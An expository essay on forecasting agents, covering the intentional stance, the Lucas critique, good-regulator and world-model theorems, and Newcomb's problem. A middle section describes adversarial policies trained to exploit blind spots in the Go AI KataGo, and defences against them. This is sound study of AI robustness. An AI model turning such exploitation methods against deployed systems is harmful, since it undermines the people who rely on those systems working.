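To predict a chess computer's moves from the physical stance, a player would follow currents through its circuits. From the design stance, she would read the program and work out what it does in a given position, trusting that the hardware doesn't fail. Dennett thought that the best chess computers were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. The player does better to take the intentional stance, looking for the computer's best available move and expecting it to play that move.

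A forecaster needs a model of the mechanism only for the physical and design stances. In the intentional stance, she assumes instead that the agent is competent, and how much she can predict depends on her own ability. The player in Dennett's chess example is strong enough to recognise good moves, so he can predict some of his opponent's. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to do this and can predict only who will win.

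### Moves and preferences

In an online forum exchange about what a future superintelligence might want from people, one contributor argued that we know far too little about such a mind to guess. Another answered that we can't predict a chess engine's exact moves either, but we still have some idea whether it would sooner give up a pawn or a queen. The first replied that people have a good theory of chess and long experience with it, but nothing comparable for a superintelligence's decisions. The second said that people understand only human-level play, and that the simple rules of chess are enough to show that a queen is worth more than a pawn.

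The second contributor is right that we can know a player's preferences without knowing its moves. A novice who knows that the goal is checkmate and that a queen is much more mobile than a pawn can infer that a strong engine will usually give up a pawn first, although it will give up its queen if that forces mate.

But the inference depends on the goal as well as the rules. In a variant called losing chess, the first player to get rid of all their pieces wins. A novice who didn't know which of the two games an engine was playing couldn't predict whether it would try to keep its queen. The first contributor is therefore right that the chess example doesn't by itself carry over to a superintelligence. To predict what a superintelligence would prefer, we would need independent reason to think we knew its goal and the rules that limit it.

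Those limits make some things predictable even in ordinary chess. Arbital points out that a novice can't imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. She is certain of this because the program can only choose legal moves. She might be less certain that a human opponent who was losing badly wouldn't upset the board.

### Records that stop applying

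Someone who doesn't know a system's goals can still predict its behavior from what it has done before. In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell described a chicken whose keeper feeds it every day of its life and then wrings its neck. Suppose the chicken forecasts its meals with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating a probability from past results. After *n* feedings in *n* days, the rule gives a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the chicken will be fed the next day. After 99 days, this is 100/101, or about 99 percent. The Elo formula gives the same figure for a player with an 800-point lead. The chicken's estimate rises with each feeding, so it is highest on the morning the keeper kills it.

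Prey that fail to recognise a new predator have never met its cues, but the chicken knows its keeper's footsteps and doesn't know why he feeds it. If it knew that he was fattening it for the table, it could take each meal as a sign that its slaughter was nearer. It could also have learned that it would be killed from a record that included what had happened to older chickens on the farm. In neither case would it need to know anything about the keeper's brain.

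A record can also become an unreliable guide when the forecaster acts on it. For example, a bank might have a heavily guarded vault that nobody has robbed in forty years. A new manager notices that the guards cost $500,000 a year and that the bank has lost nothing to robbery. He concludes that robbery isn't a danger there and dismisses the guards.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the vault holds $10 million and a thief counts being caught as a loss of $5 million. With guards, she has a 99 percent chance of being caught, so a robbery is worth 0.01 × $10 million − 0.99 × $5 million = −$4.85 million to her. Without them, the chance falls to 20 percent, and the robbery is worth 0.8 × $10 million − 0.2 × $5 million = $7 million. The guards were what kept her away, so she will come now that they have gone.

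The manager's record accurately showed how likely a robbery was if he kept the guards, but he needed to know how likely one was if he didn't. The economist Robert Lucas raised the same problem in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), in an objection now called the Lucas critique. Economists had been estimating from past data how people behave, then using the estimates to predict the effects of new policies. But people's behaviour depends on the policy they expect, so a change of policy can alter the pattern on which the forecast relies. For instance, unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high. If a government deliberately raises inflation to reduce unemployment, workers may come to expect higher prices and ask for higher wages, and the benefit disappears.

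Lucas's remedy was to model what people want and what constrains them, since these are less likely to change with the policy. The manager could do the same with a rough idea of what thieves want and what they can find out about the vault, or he could look at what has happened to unguarded vaults elsewhere. Either way, he would learn how robberies depend on guards. This is a causal fact, and some theorists have tried to prove that any agent able to cope with enough changes of this kind must have learned a causal model. But the fact is about incentives, and he can learn it without simulating the thieves.

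The same difficulty arises with predictors that react to people. Nozick's being has an excellent record with people who made up their minds in the usual ways. Someone who tosses a coin to decide which boxes to take is using a different policy from those people, so she can't assume that the being will predict her choice as accurately.

### The attack on KataGo

A strong record can mislead even when the rules are simple and the goal is known. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, capture enemy stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo was beating Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, Yudkowsky (2016) was struck by how evenly matched the games looked to human players, although AlphaGo won them. AlphaGo then lost the fourth game, and he added a note that the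 way it had lost partly invalidated his post.

Programs soon became much stronger than AlphaGo. The strongest available to the public is KataGo, which learned by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. At 4,096 visits, it is far stronger than any human in ordinary play.

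In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, to look for a weakness in a frozen copy of KataGo. They could feed any position into KataGo's network and see its output, but they couldn't inspect the numbers inside it. The adversary played many games against the copy and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to generate KataGo's replies. Because the adversary started out playing randomly, the researchers trained it first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against later ones, and finally against versions that searched more deeply.

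The adversary's lookahead copied its opponent only in part, taking moves straight from the opponent's network and leaving out the search. Wang and colleagues also built a version that reproduced KataGo's whole search at each step. This version multiplied the computation required and didn't improve the final adversary's results against opponents using up to 128 visits, though there were signs that it would help against opponents that searched more.

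The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass while behind under the scoring rules in use, since two passes in a row end a game of Go. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo with the search switched off. After the researchers added a rule to stop KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games against it.

A new adversary, trained the same way against this version, exploited a more serious weakness. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99 percent for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72 percent of 50 games at 10 million visits, which would take KataGo more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Training the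 adversary took about 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo.

The adversary plays Go so badly that it loses to human amateurs, yet it wins 97.3 percent of its games against KataGo. To win that often, it would need an Elo rating about 620 points above KataGo's. The amateurs who beat it would need even higher ratings, although KataGo would easily beat them in a normal game. No set of Elo ratings can fit these results, because the formula gives each player one number and can't represent a cycle like rock-paper-scissors. KataGo was strong, but only against opponents who played in familiar ways.

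One of the researchers, the Go expert Kellin Pelrine, then studied records of the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack himself. Playing without computer assistance on a public Go server, he won more than 90 percent of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot unconnected to the research team. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would be virtually certain to beat anyone. He also beat Leela Zero, a different program that the adversary had never trained against. Other people have since used the attack on several more programs.

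KataGo had been in wide use since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. Finding it took a great many games against a copy. Somebody might have found it by chance in ordinary play, so the copy may not have been necessary, but it seems to have helped a good deal. Once the weakness was known, Pelrine needed to know only that KataGo misjudged rings, which is an outcome model of one kind of position. He didn't need a copy or an explanation of why KataGo misjudged them.

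From the intentional stance, a program that wants to win and sees far ahead should protect a huge group of stones, so the failure is baffling. The design stance offers an explanation. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about later work on the attack, KataGo's developer said that such rings are rare when the program plays itself, so it has too little data to learn them well. The rings also vary enormously in size, shape and surrounding groups, and the program doesn't seem to apply what it has learned from other fights. An attacker probably finds one or two flaws among many and keeps using them.

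### Patching the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began training it to resist the attack by starting 0.08 percent of its practice games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against KataGo, which used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired networks, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47 percent of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

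In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this repair and two other defences. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. For the other, the researchers built a Go program on a vision transformer instead of KataGo's usual type of neural network. The usual type combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, which might have explained why KataGo lost track of large rings.

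The new attackers still won a large share of their games:

| Program attacked | Defence | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Practice on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | More practice, including newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Training against each new attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
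| Vision transformer | Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

Each row has a different attacker, so the table doesn't show how one attack performed over time. Each round of training worked well against attacks the defender had already faced, and required few resources compared with finding the attacks. The defences also weakened some new attacks. One attacker that Tseng and colleagues trained against the nine-round network won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096.

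Another attacker found a weakness unrelated to rings. It set up positions in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then couldn't recapture because Go forbids repeating an earlier board position. The attack won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. Someone who had studied only the ring attack and its repair would not have foreseen it.

The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024. The project has since released stronger networks, including a large one in April 2026, but their greater strength doesn't show that the weakness is gone. The developers say on KataGo's website that the ratings come from games among KataGo networks, which may mildly inflate them. They include a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but these games can't reveal a blind spot that all the networks share.

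### A forecast that survived a surprise

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 in three games with a two-stone handicap, which gave him an estimated lead of 18 points at the start. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), some analysts had suggested that a human might need six stones, and many experts would have counted a single win as a success.

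Shin Jin-seo hadn't expected to foresee KataGo's moves. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Shin Jin-seo targets two wins in landmark Go showdown against KataGo*, he put his chances below 10 percent if a game turned into a fight, and at 60 to 70 percent if he could take it into the endgame. This simple outcome model was enough to give him a plan to avoid fighting. He didn't simulate KataGo itself, but he had trained intensively against a close substitute, a program about as strong, and at first couldn't win a single game against it with a two-stone handicap.

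Shin's more detailed preparation fared badly. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that KataGo's second move in the first game was one that human players rarely make. Shin thought the move might have been a small mistake, but said it had made a month of preparation useless. He later lost his lead in a fierce fight on the lower side of the board and resigned.

The simpler forecast was more accurate. In the deciding game, KataGo again opened differently, but Shin concentrated on territory and avoided fights. His chance of winning never fell below 95 percent, according to computer analysis. Three games are too few to confirm his percentages, and he said afterwards that he still couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones.

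## Do theorems show that a successful agent must contain a model?

Shin Jin-seo planned his win against KataGo from a rough forecast of how two kinds of game would go. Since 1970, however, several theorists have published proofs that seem to show that any agent that does well in an environment must contain a model of it. Whether this means an agent must contain a model of a predictor to do well against it depends on how the proofs define a model and what they assume about the environment.

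### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these proofs concerns regulators, devices or animals that keep something steady despite disturbances. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, give the example of a hunter shooting at a pheasant that flies past at varying angles and in varying winds. The hunter regulates well if he adjusts his aim so that he always hits the bird.

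Conant and Ashby write S for what happens in the system, R for the regulator's response and Z for the outcome, which S and R together determine. A regulator succeeds if it makes the entropy of the outcome as small as possible:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy measures how scattered the outcomes are, and it is zero when the outcome is always the same. According to the theorem, the simplest regulator that minimizes entropy follows a mapping from S to R, meaning it has one fixed response to each state of the system.

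A small invented table is enough to follow the proof. The weather outside a room is cold, mild or hot, with equal probability, and the regulator has four possible responses. Each entry is the resulting room temperature.

| Weather | Heater | Nothing | Open windows | Air conditioner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 20°C | 10°C | 5°C | 5°C |
| Mild | 25°C | 20°C | 20°C | 15°C |
| Hot | 35°C | 30°C | 30°C | 20°C |

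Suppose the regulator gets the room to 20°C on cold and hot days, but on mild days it turns on the heater half the time and otherwise does nothing. The room is then at 25°C one time in six, and the entropy is 0.65 bits. If the regulator uses the heater on only a quarter of mild days, the entropy falls to 0.41 bits, and if it never does, the entropy is zero. In general, if a regulator sometimes gets different outcomes in the same weather, it can lower the entropy by shifting probability from one response to the other. A regulator with the lowest possible entropy therefore gets only one outcome in each kind of weather. It may still toss a coin on mild days between doing nothing and opening the windows, because both give 20°C. But it would do just as well if it always did nothing on those days, and its behaviour would then be a mapping from weather to response.

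Conant and Ashby call this mapping a model of the system. They admit that some optimal regulators, such as the one that tosses a coin, are not models in this sense, but they dismiss these as "unnecessarily complex". They conclude that engineers who want a good regulator must make a model, and that a brain must too if it is to keep the organism alive efficiently. The model might also develop as the regulator improves, without anyone building it on purpose.

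Few people would call a rule such as "if it's cold, turn on the heater" a model of the weather, since nobody could use it to predict how long a cold spell will last. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, wrote that the original theorem's paper might have "the most misleading title and summary" he had seen on a piece of mathematics, because people who make a model usually try to reconstruct the system. *thoughts on the good regulator theorem*, another online commentary, calls the main result "correct but trivial".

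The mapping may not even distinguish one state from another. If a cellar stays at 12°C whatever the weather as long as nobody touches the heater, the best regulator always does nothing, and this too is a mapping from weather to response. The theorem also uses an odd measure of success, the entropy of the outcome, which would be zero even if a regulator kept a room at a steady 35°C. The regulator in the theorem responds to a state it can already detect, so it doesn't have to forecast anything. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves a version for regulators with imperfect knowledge of their environment.

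The walker on the hill path already has a model by Conant and Ashby's standard. She goes round if there is a snake and walks on if there isn't, and this rule is a mapping from the state of the path to an act. The theorem gives her no reason to learn anything more about snakes.

### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, agree that Conant and Ashby didn't prove what their title claims. They offer a different theorem, in which a regulator has a model if an observer can consistently treat it as having beliefs about its environment.

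For example, suppose a room warms by one degree a minute when its thermostat is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. Each minute, the thermostat measures the temperature and switches on at 19°C or below, switches off at 21°C or above, and otherwise stays as it was. The goal is to keep the room between 19°C and 21°C. If the thermostat starts on at 19°C or 20°C, or off at 20°C or 21°C, it will always remain in one of these four combinations of setting and temperature. Virgo and colleagues call a collection like this a regulating set. It contains at least one combination, all its combinations satisfy the goal, and each leads to a combination in the set.

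An observer can now attribute beliefs to the thermostat. When it is on, she treats it as believing that the room is at 19°C or 20°C, and when it is off, as believing that the room is at 20°C or 21°C. In symbols, if R is the regulating set, x the thermostat's state and y the room's temperature, the attributed belief is

ψ(x) = { y : (x, y) is in R }

These beliefs change as a sensible person's would. Someone who thought the room was at 19°C or 20°C and then heated it for a minute would expect 20°C or 21°C. If the thermostat measures 21°C, it switches off, and the belief attributed to it becomes "20°C or 21°C". This belief is less precise than the measurement justifies, but the definition allows an agent to forget what it doesn't need.

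Since every good regulator has a regulating set, an observer can treat every good regulator as having a model. Virgo and colleagues don't need Conant and Ashby's restriction to the simplest regulators, but they allow the model to be trivial. A doorstop has only one internal state, so the belief an observer attributes to it never changes, and they doubt that anyone should take that belief seriously. At the other extreme, the beliefs attributed to a detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects would reflect what he really knows about the case.

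The theory develops Dennett's intentional stance, and the model belongs to the observer as much as to the regulator. In the thermostat example, the observer had to know how fast the room warms and cools to find the regulating set, but the thermostat needs only its two switching points. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that a designer should always begin by building a model.

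### Agents that cope with changes

A stronger argument for models starts from agents that still do well after their environment changes. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) study interventions, changes in which something from outside sets or alters a variable instead of leaving it to its usual causes.

Suppose someone looks at a barometer each morning to decide whether to carry an umbrella. While the barometer works normally, all she needs is a record of past readings and rain. If she learns that a child has jammed the needle at "low", she should ignore the reading, but she can't work that out from the record alone. She also has to know that the needle responds to the weather and doesn't affect it.

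Richens and Everitt prove that an agent who copes with enough interventions must have learned a causal model. This is a diagram of which variables directly cause which, together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. They measure the agent's success by regret, which in their work is the gap between what the best policy for the altered environment would earn on average and what the agent earns:

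δ = E[U | best policy] − E[U | agent's policy]

(Learning theorists also use the word for a shortfall against the best fixed action on a record, a lower standard that some learners can meet without any model of their opponent.)

The proof shows how to recover the causal model from the agent's choices. Suppose carrying the umbrella costs 5 units and getting wet costs 10, so the agent should carry it when the chance of rain is above one half. An experimenter who can make it rain tells her that he will do so with probability q and will otherwise leave the weather alone. If the natural chance of rain is p, the total chance is now

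q + (1 − q)p

The experimenter tries different values of q and notes the value at which she starts to carry the umbrella. If she switches at q = 0.375, then p, the natural chance of rain, must be 0.2. He learns this from her choices, without asking her about the weather or examining her brain.

An agent who isn't quite optimal may switch slightly too early or too late. If her regret is at most 0.1 units, the experimenter's estimate of p can be wrong by about 0.016, and if her regret is at most 0.2 units, it can be wrong by about 0.03. Richens and Everitt prove a general bound of this kind. For each variable v, the recovered probability P′ satisfies

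|P′(v | causes of v) − P(v | causes of v)| ≤ γ(δ)

where γ(0) = 0 and γ grows in proportion to δ while the regret is small. An optimal agent's choices thus reveal the exact causal model, while a slightly worse agent's choices reveal an approximate one, perhaps with some weak causal links missing. They also prove the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model has enough information to keep its regret low.

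The theorem assumes a very capable agent, one that does well under every local intervention on every variable in the environment, including variables it can't see, and under random mixtures of these interventions. The agent knows which intervention has occurred but can't practise in the new conditions. Richens and Everitt compare the agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a treatment. To judge their risks without experimenting on them, she has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause their symptoms.

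There are also two conditions on the environment. The best policy must depend on what the environment is like, which rules out the cellar where doing nothing always works. The agent's decision must also not change the parts of the environment that affect its utility, just as carrying an umbrella doesn't change the weather. Richens and Everitt expected that they could remove this second condition. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) credits Ceriscioli and Mohan with extending the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions that affect the environment.

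An agent that faces only a few kinds of change needs less causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt expect its choices to reveal some of the causal model, but not all of it. The bank manager who dismissed his guards needed to know the effects of one particular change, and so did the governments that Lucas criticised. The walker would need to know about the snake's nervous system only if she had to cope with people drugging snakes in various ways.

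### Agents that can reach many goals

Other theorems keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that can pursue any goal made up of several steps, such as reaching one place and then another. A goal's depth is its number of steps. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.

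They recover a transition model, which gives the probability of each next state for each current state and act. A robot at a sticky door illustrates how. The door opens on 30 percent of pushes and then shuts again. An experimenter has the robot choose between two tasks by first stepping left or right. It succeeds at the left task if the door opens at most k times in ten pushes, and at the right task if the door opens more than k times.

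| k | Chance of success after stepping left | Chance of success after stepping right | Better first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Right |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Left |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Left |

A robot that always chooses the better task switches from right to left at k = 3, so the experimenter can infer that the door opens on about three pushes in ten. More pushes give him a finer estimate. He can repeat the procedure for every other combination of state, act and next state, and each time he needs to watch only the robot's first step.

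For an agent with failure rate δ on goals of depth n, the recovered probability P̂ differs from the true probability P by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The possible error shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle longer goals. If δ is 0.1, the bound for the sticky door is about 0.07 when n is 101 and about 0.007 when n is 10,001. The agent can still be badly wrong about rare events. For something that happens one time in a thousand, the bound at n = 101 is almost five times the true probability.

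The requirement to contain a model does not extend to short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must reach immediately after its first act, nobody can deduce anything about the individual transition probabilities from its policy. An agent that always presses the more reliable of two buttons will press the same one whether they work 90 and 80 percent of the time or 30 and 20 percent. The walker's choice doesn't depend on an exact probability either, since she would still go round the snake if a bite were twice as likely.

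Richens and colleagues also tested the method on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 possible acts. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

### Implicit models and what they are models of

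Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent must learn a model of its environment to become good at a wide range of long tasks. The model may be only implicit. An explicit model is a part of the agent that it can use to predict the results of its actions, as KataGo's search uses the rules of Go to explore continuations. An implicit model is information that somebody could work out from the agent's choices, even if no part of the agent represents it separately.

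The robot at the door might have only an enormous list of what to do for each goal and history. The experimenter could still recover the transition probabilities from the list, though the robot might be unable to. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) remarks that the term "world model" is surprisingly ambiguous, and that people can view even a policy as implicitly containing one.

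The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't need internal representations, because the world is its own best model. The theorem shows that a sufficiently general agent must learn the information in a transition model, but it doesn't refute the idea that the agent could act well without representing that information explicitly.

A transition model is an unusually complete outcome model, because its steps can be chained together to simulate the environment from one state to the next. But it doesn't describe anything below the level of those states. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent sees the whole state and that nothing else, apart from chance, affects what happens next. The theorem wouldn't cover a snake whose unseen hunger makes it more likely to strike for several days in a row.

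The barometer example shows how the two Richens results differ. In a fixed environment, an agent may be able to reach every goal without knowing whether the weather moves the needle or the reverse, because the same transition probabilities can fit both. An agent that must cope with jammed needles has to know which causes which. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. So under the 2024 theorem, the agent does need a mechanism model, at least of the causal links between the variables that might change.

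### Chance and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided that their failure rate is below one half. This limit is needed because a robot that chose between the two tasks at the door by tossing a coin would succeed half the time for every k. It would succeed at least half as often as the best robot, but its choices would reveal nothing about the door.

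Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that can't see the whole state. Strangely, it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. A blindfolded robot that wandered at random would eventually push the door ten times, so it would only have to choose the right first step. To do that reliably, it would need to know how often the door opens, although it would never find out whether it had succeeded. The reason is that the goals concern what really happens to the door. Cifuentes points out that the robot could be optimal without knowing the underlying world if the goals concerned only what it could observe.

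*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) considers agents that bet on what they will observe after a given series of actions and have to do well only on average. Suppose the right side of a bet wins at least 80 percent of the time. An agent whose success rate on that bet is within 3 percent of the best possible can choose the wrong side at most 4 percent of the time. To bet this well, the agent needs a memory that distinguishes between past experiences that call for opposite bets. The memory doesn't have to represent the hidden states behind those experiences, because different hidden processes can produce the same observations. It also doesn't have to represent any distinction that the bets never test.

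Nayebi also proves that even a perfect transition model isn't enough to answer every question about causes. Suppose two drugs each cure half of all patients. An agent could know both figures exactly and still not know whether a patient who recovered on one drug would have recovered on the other, because the figures are the same whether the drugs cure the same people or different ones.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* points out that in the two Richens results, the agent already knows which task or environment it faces. The paper instead studies agents that can rely only on their own history, so whatever they know about the environment must be in their memory.

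### When the environment predicts the agent

In these theorems, the environment doesn't respond to the agent's policy. Conant and Ashby hold the probabilities of the system's states fixed while they compare regulators. In Richens and Everitt's framework, the agent's policy doesn't change the probabilities of the environment's variables. For Richens and colleagues, the next state depends only on the current state and act, so any two agents that do the same thing in the same state face the same probabilities for the next state.

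This is not true in Newcomb's problem. Suppose one agent has a policy of taking one box, and another has a policy of taking both but picks up only the opaque box by mistake. If the predictor foresaw their policies but not the mistake, the first agent gets $1,000,000 and the second gets nothing. They performed the same act in front of identical-looking closed boxes, so no single transition probability can describe both outcomes.

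Counting the forecast as part of the state wouldn't fix this. The 2025 theorem requires the agent to see the whole state, so she would know whether the opaque box was full before she chose. Her policy would also affect which state she started in, which the theorem doesn't allow. The theorem can more easily cover an opponent who only learns from her past moves, because the state can include a record of them. The difficulty comes from a predictor that responds to what she would do in situations that haven't arisen.

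Richens and Everitt's method of watching for the point at which an agent changes its mind can still reveal something here. An EDT agent switches from two boxes to one when the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05 percent. An experimenter who varied the accuracy and told her each time could learn from her choices that she takes it into account. If he switched to an equally accurate predictor that worked differently, she would choose as before, so her choices would give no evidence that she had a model of how either predictor worked. A CDT agent would take both boxes every time, so her choices wouldn't even show whether she knew the predictor's accuracy.

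## Does the right choice in Newcomb's problem depend on how the predictor works?

An EDT agent who treats equally accurate predictors alike has to be careful about what "accurate" means. One predictor may be right about 90 percent of a crowd because it is right about 90 percent of the people who take one box and 90 percent of the people who take both. Another may be right about 90 percent because it always predicts one-boxing and 90 percent of the crowd takes one box. The agent should respond differently to these two predictors.

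### What accuracy settles

Let *a* be the chance that the opaque box is full if the agent takes it alone, and *b* the chance that it is full if she takes both boxes. Under EDT, the two acts are worth

V(one box) = a × $1,000,000

V(both boxes) = b × $1,000,000 + $1,000

so she should take one box when a − b is more than 0.001. If the predictor has the same accuracy *p* for both kinds of chooser, a is p and b is 1 − p. The condition becomes 2p − 1 > 0.001, or p > 0.5005, which gives the threshold of 50.05 percent. The threshold depends on the money at stake. With $10,000 in the opaque box instead of $1,000,000, p would have to exceed 0.55.

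When the two accuracies differ, EDT recommends one-boxing only if their average exceeds 0.5005, as the philosopher David Lewis noted for a related problem. This can produce odd advice. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) imagines a predictor that correctly predicts 20 percent of one-boxers and 90 percent of two-boxers. The opaque box is then full for 20 percent of one-boxers and 10 percent of two-boxers. The expected payoff is $200,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing, so an EDT agent should take only the opaque box, even though she has an 80 percent chance of getting nothing. Neal wonders whether people who call themselves followers of EDT would do this.

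A CDT agent can ignore all of these figures, provided she knows that her choice has no effect on what is in the box.

### Three predictors with the same record

Imagine three predictors, each right about 90 percent of the people it meets.

One predictor uses the agent's notes and a long record of her past arguments to follow her reasoning to its conclusion without a mistake. A careless assistant then puts the wrong amount in the box one time in ten.

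Another predictor looks only at a gene, which half the population carries. Nine in ten carriers take one box, and nine in ten non-carriers take both. The predictor fills the opaque box for every carrier and for nobody else.

The last predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone without examining them, because nine in ten people in its town take one box. It therefore fills every box.

| How the predictor forecasts | Box full if she takes one | Box full if she takes both | CDT | EDT | FDT |
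|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works through her reasoning | 90% | 10% | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Looks at a gene | 90% | 10% | Both boxes | One box | Both boxes (disputed) |
| Always forecasts one-boxing | 100% | 100% | Both boxes | Both boxes | Both boxes |

Against the predictor that always forecasts one-boxing, the agent gets $1,001,000 if she takes both boxes and $1,000,000 if she takes one. Two-boxing gains her $1,000 for certain, and all three theories recommend it. The predictor is right 90 percent of the time overall, but it is right about every one-boxer and wrong about every two-boxer. The philosopher Isaac Levi pointed out in 1975 that a high overall success rate doesn't determine the success rate for each choice.

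An EDT agent who knew only that the predictor was 90 percent accurate would not have enough information to choose. She could get the rest from a record that listed one-boxers and two-boxers separately and showed that both groups always found the money. So she needs a better outcome model, which she can get without a mechanism model.

The gene is different because learning something about the mechanism could change her choice. If a genetic test showed whether she was a carrier, she would know whether the box was full. Taking it alone would then give her no further evidence about its contents, so an EDT agent would take both boxes whatever the result. Even without a test, she might feel a strong pull towards taking one box and recognise it as an effect of the gene. Defenders of EDT call this the "tickle defence" and use it to explain why an EDT agent may smoke in the lesion problem. She has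 already noticed her craving, so smoking gives her no more evidence about whether she has the lesion.

### Where FDT draws the line

CDT and EDT each recommend the same choice whether the predictor studies the agent's reasoning or her gene. An FDT agent distinguishes between the two cases, even though the percentages are identical, because she considers logical dependence. This is the link between two computations of the same function, such as the two calculators' answers to one sum. If the predictor works through her reasoning, its forecast and her choice are linked in this way, so she takes one box. Her gene would be the same whatever her reasoning concluded, so she treats it like the lesion and takes both boxes.

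William MacAskill questions this distinction in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He starts with a physical trait that inclines people to take one box and also, through some natural process, causes money to be in that box. Since nobody is predicting anything, an FDT agent takes both boxes. MacAskill then adds a second agent, who predicts the choice from the trait and puts in the money accordingly. Because there is now a predictor, he presumes that an FDT agent would want to take one box. The trait is correlated with the money exactly as before, and he finds it arbitrary that the advice should change because an agent now places the money.

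A defender of FDT can answer that someone who reads a gene doesn't represent the chooser's decision procedure, so the chooser should take both boxes in either case. That answer deals with the gene, but it is less helpful for predictors that know more about her. Suppose the predictor also knows her education, then her favourite authors, then the essays she has written on decision theory. At some point this information becomes a model of how she decides, and FDT gives no precise rule for when.

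MacAskill's other example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not. Whether the two machines compute the same function seems to depend on what people in that country mean by the sign. If so, an FDT agent might know every detail of the predictor's machinery and still not know whether its forecast depends logically on her decision. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory method for finding such dependences, and this example suggests that the gap is serious.

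### Forecasts made from statistics

Neal tries to make the question easier by describing predictors that, unlike the gene or the perfect reader of arguments, someone with enough money and few scruples could build today. Such a predictor sorts people into groups by ordinary facts, such as where they were born, how tall they are and whether they have taken a philosophy course. It gives a sample of people what they wrongly believe is a real Newcomb problem, perhaps with bribed witnesses to vouch for the predictor's accuracy, and records how often each group takes one box. It then predicts each newcomer's choice from her group's record.

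One of his examples has two groups. The predictor doesn't simply forecast each group's more common choice, because it would then be right about 73 percent of one-boxers and 89 percent of two-boxers. To make the two figures equal, it fills some of the larger group's boxes at random:

| Group | Share of population | Members who take one box | Boxes the predictor fills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 80% | 5% | 13.9% |
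| Smaller | 20% | 55% | 100% |

The predictor now correctly predicts the choices of 77 percent of one-boxers and 77 percent of two-boxers. An agent who knows the whole table, but not which group she belongs to, should expect $770,000 from taking one box and $231,000 from taking both, so under EDT she takes one.

If she finds out that she is in the larger group, her box has a 13.9 percent chance of being full whatever she does, so taking one box has an expected value of $139,000 and taking both has an expected value of $140,000. If she is in the smaller group, the figures are $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. An EDT agent who knows her group therefore takes both boxes in either case. Before she knew it, taking one box was evidence only about which group she was in, because about 73 percent of one-boxers belong to the smaller group, compared with 11 percent of two-boxers.

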